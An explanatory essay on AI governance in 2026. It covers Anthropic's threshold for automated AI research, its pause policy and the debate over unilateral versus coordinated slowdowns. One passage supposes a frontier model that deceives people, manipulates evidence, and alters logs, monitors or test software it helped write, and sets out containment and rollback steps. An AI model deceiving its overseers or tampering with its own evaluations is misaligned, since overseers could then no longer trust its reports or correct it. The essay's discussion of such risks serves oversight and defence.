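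Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model that crossed this threshold might lead to one that crossed the biological and cyber thresholds before the developer had prepared for either.

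Deception makes every other finding less reliable. By this stage, the model may have written monitoring software, graded other models and summarised the test results that managers rely on. Anthropic's policy calls for "very high evidentiary standards" in this situation, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

The developer should freeze the model at once and bar it from working on its own tests, monitors and successors. People should repeat the most important tests with software the model has never been able to change. They should then look for when the deception began, return to a checkpoint from before then, and change the rewards that seem to have caused it. The new run should use data or code from the deceptive model only if people have reviewed it. The developer should keep one encrypted copy of that model for research, with a fixed deletion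 date, and delete all other copies.

Anthropic is testing a waiting period that would help with this choice. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend.

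A fixed wait is a sensible minimum for a model that appears honest. If a model has already deceived people, the wait should not end until investigators can explain the deception, which they may not be able to do in 90 days. If they find no cause, or find deception at every checkpoint, the developer should not continue from any checkpoint and will need to start a new run with a different training recipe.

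Two other findings would change the plan. If the model deceived people only when a test had told it to play a deceptive role, the developer could treat the deception as evidence of ability alone and resume training, with a waiting period before the model helps build its successors. If the model had altered logs or test software, the results that cleared earlier checkpoints would be in doubt too, and the developer would have to return to the last checkpoint it had tested with tools the model could not access.

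### Whether a developer should stop alone

Following these recommendations takes weeks or months, and competitors may keep going in that time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on Amodei's November essay, reports his view that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. On that basis, he called Anthropic's six-week delay (about half of a three-month lead) "very substantial".

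Anthropic's policy gives the main argument against a company pausing on its own. If others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky adds that a company that pauses alone may persuade nobody. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects outsiders would mostly see a pause in this zone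 as "crying wolf", but he can imagine a future in which a company's best option would be to stop alone to warn others.

He also felt that the old policy put distorting pressure on risk assessments. This is a serious objection to any automatic pause rule, because staff who believe the pause would do harm have a reason not to report the crossing that would trigger it. A developer can reduce this pressure by giving the assessment to people who don't decide on the response, or by inviting outsiders to repeat it.

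Critics of Anthropic's change think a promise with exceptions for competition is hardly a promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong (2026), one commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding. A comment about a promise to pause that the company can change at any time reads, "That's not how commitments work." Another calls the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also pointed out that his earlier writing on such commitments had included escape clauses.

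*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for halting advanced AI development, as saying he would feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. A reader asked where he had previously called the policy empty.

The critics are right about the close race that Anthropic fears. When it has no clear lead, the company promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. One careless competitor therefore releases it from that promise. If every company adopted the same wording, they could all carry on while each waited for the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

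Whether conditional promises can work depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so none would keep a promise to stop. But the companies may be in an assurance game, where each would rather stop if it were sure that the others had. Conditional promises can then lead to a joint pause, provided the companies can check on one another. Karnofsky doubts this and does not see the race as a coordination problem.

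Amodei is more hopeful about coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then agreeing on common limits among democratic countries, and finally negotiating with authoritarian governments. He calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for others. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he writes. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling advanced AI from the models of the time. With today's models, he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

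Mynavi News reports that in November he proposed a law that would let authorities block training or internal use. A company would then no longer have to rely on its competitors' goodwill, at least within the US. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in the Freedom Bunker article that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers. His first point is a good argument for courts and clear legal tests. His second is weaker if the rules apply only to the few companies that train the most capable models.

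More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026. The signatories write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they want the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could still support this request, because without such tools nobody could confirm that a rival had slowed down.

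Others want a halt that no company can opt out of. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and had over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), US Representative Greg Casar says, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so, but a US law would not bind companies in China. To address that problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. This is the most complete answer to the fear of losing the lead, but it requires the most trust between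 governments and depends on verification methods that still need development and testing.

President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making. Amodei gives some grounds for this criticism, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China and to ensure that no slowdown lets Beijing overtake the US and its allies, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China therefore has little reason to join an agreement that is meant to keep it behind.

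The events of 2026 suggest that the argument against a company pausing on its own applies mainly to long pauses. In August, OpenAI committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns, and Axios reported that this might be a first for a leading laboratory. OpenAI still released Astra the following month. Anthropic chose a six-week delay that its policy did not require. Neither case shows that a company could pause for two years and keep its position against competitors such as Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

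A developer can promise a short freeze after every threshold crossing, whatever its competitors do, and make only longer pauses depend on their actions. A developer that fears losing its lead has reason to secure the model's weights before training continues. A rival that stole them would catch up at once, without paying to train the model or having any obligation to keep its safeguards.
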